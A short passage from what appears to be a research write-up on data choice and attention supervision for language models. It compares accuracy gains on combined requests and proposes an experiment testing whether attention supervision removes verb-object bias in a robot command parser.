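More varied data can still be the better choice if the developer knows what is missing. In the experiment on combined requests, phrase-level supervision raised accuracy from 33.6% to 46.8%, but adding 16 more combined requests instead raised it to 53.5%. Doing both raised it to 61.7%. The ordinary Llama model's low score after training on the medium set suggests that more data of the same kind can be a poor substitute.

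Attention supervision for the robot parser would need no new annotation, because Mensio and colleagues have already marked the discriminant words in every command. One could train one parser with attention supervision and another with a few dozen extra commands that pair rare verbs with familiar objects, then test both parsers on the verb and object swaps described earlier. If the supervised parser attended to "inspect" but still predicted Taking, the supervision would have corrected the attention map without removing the bias.
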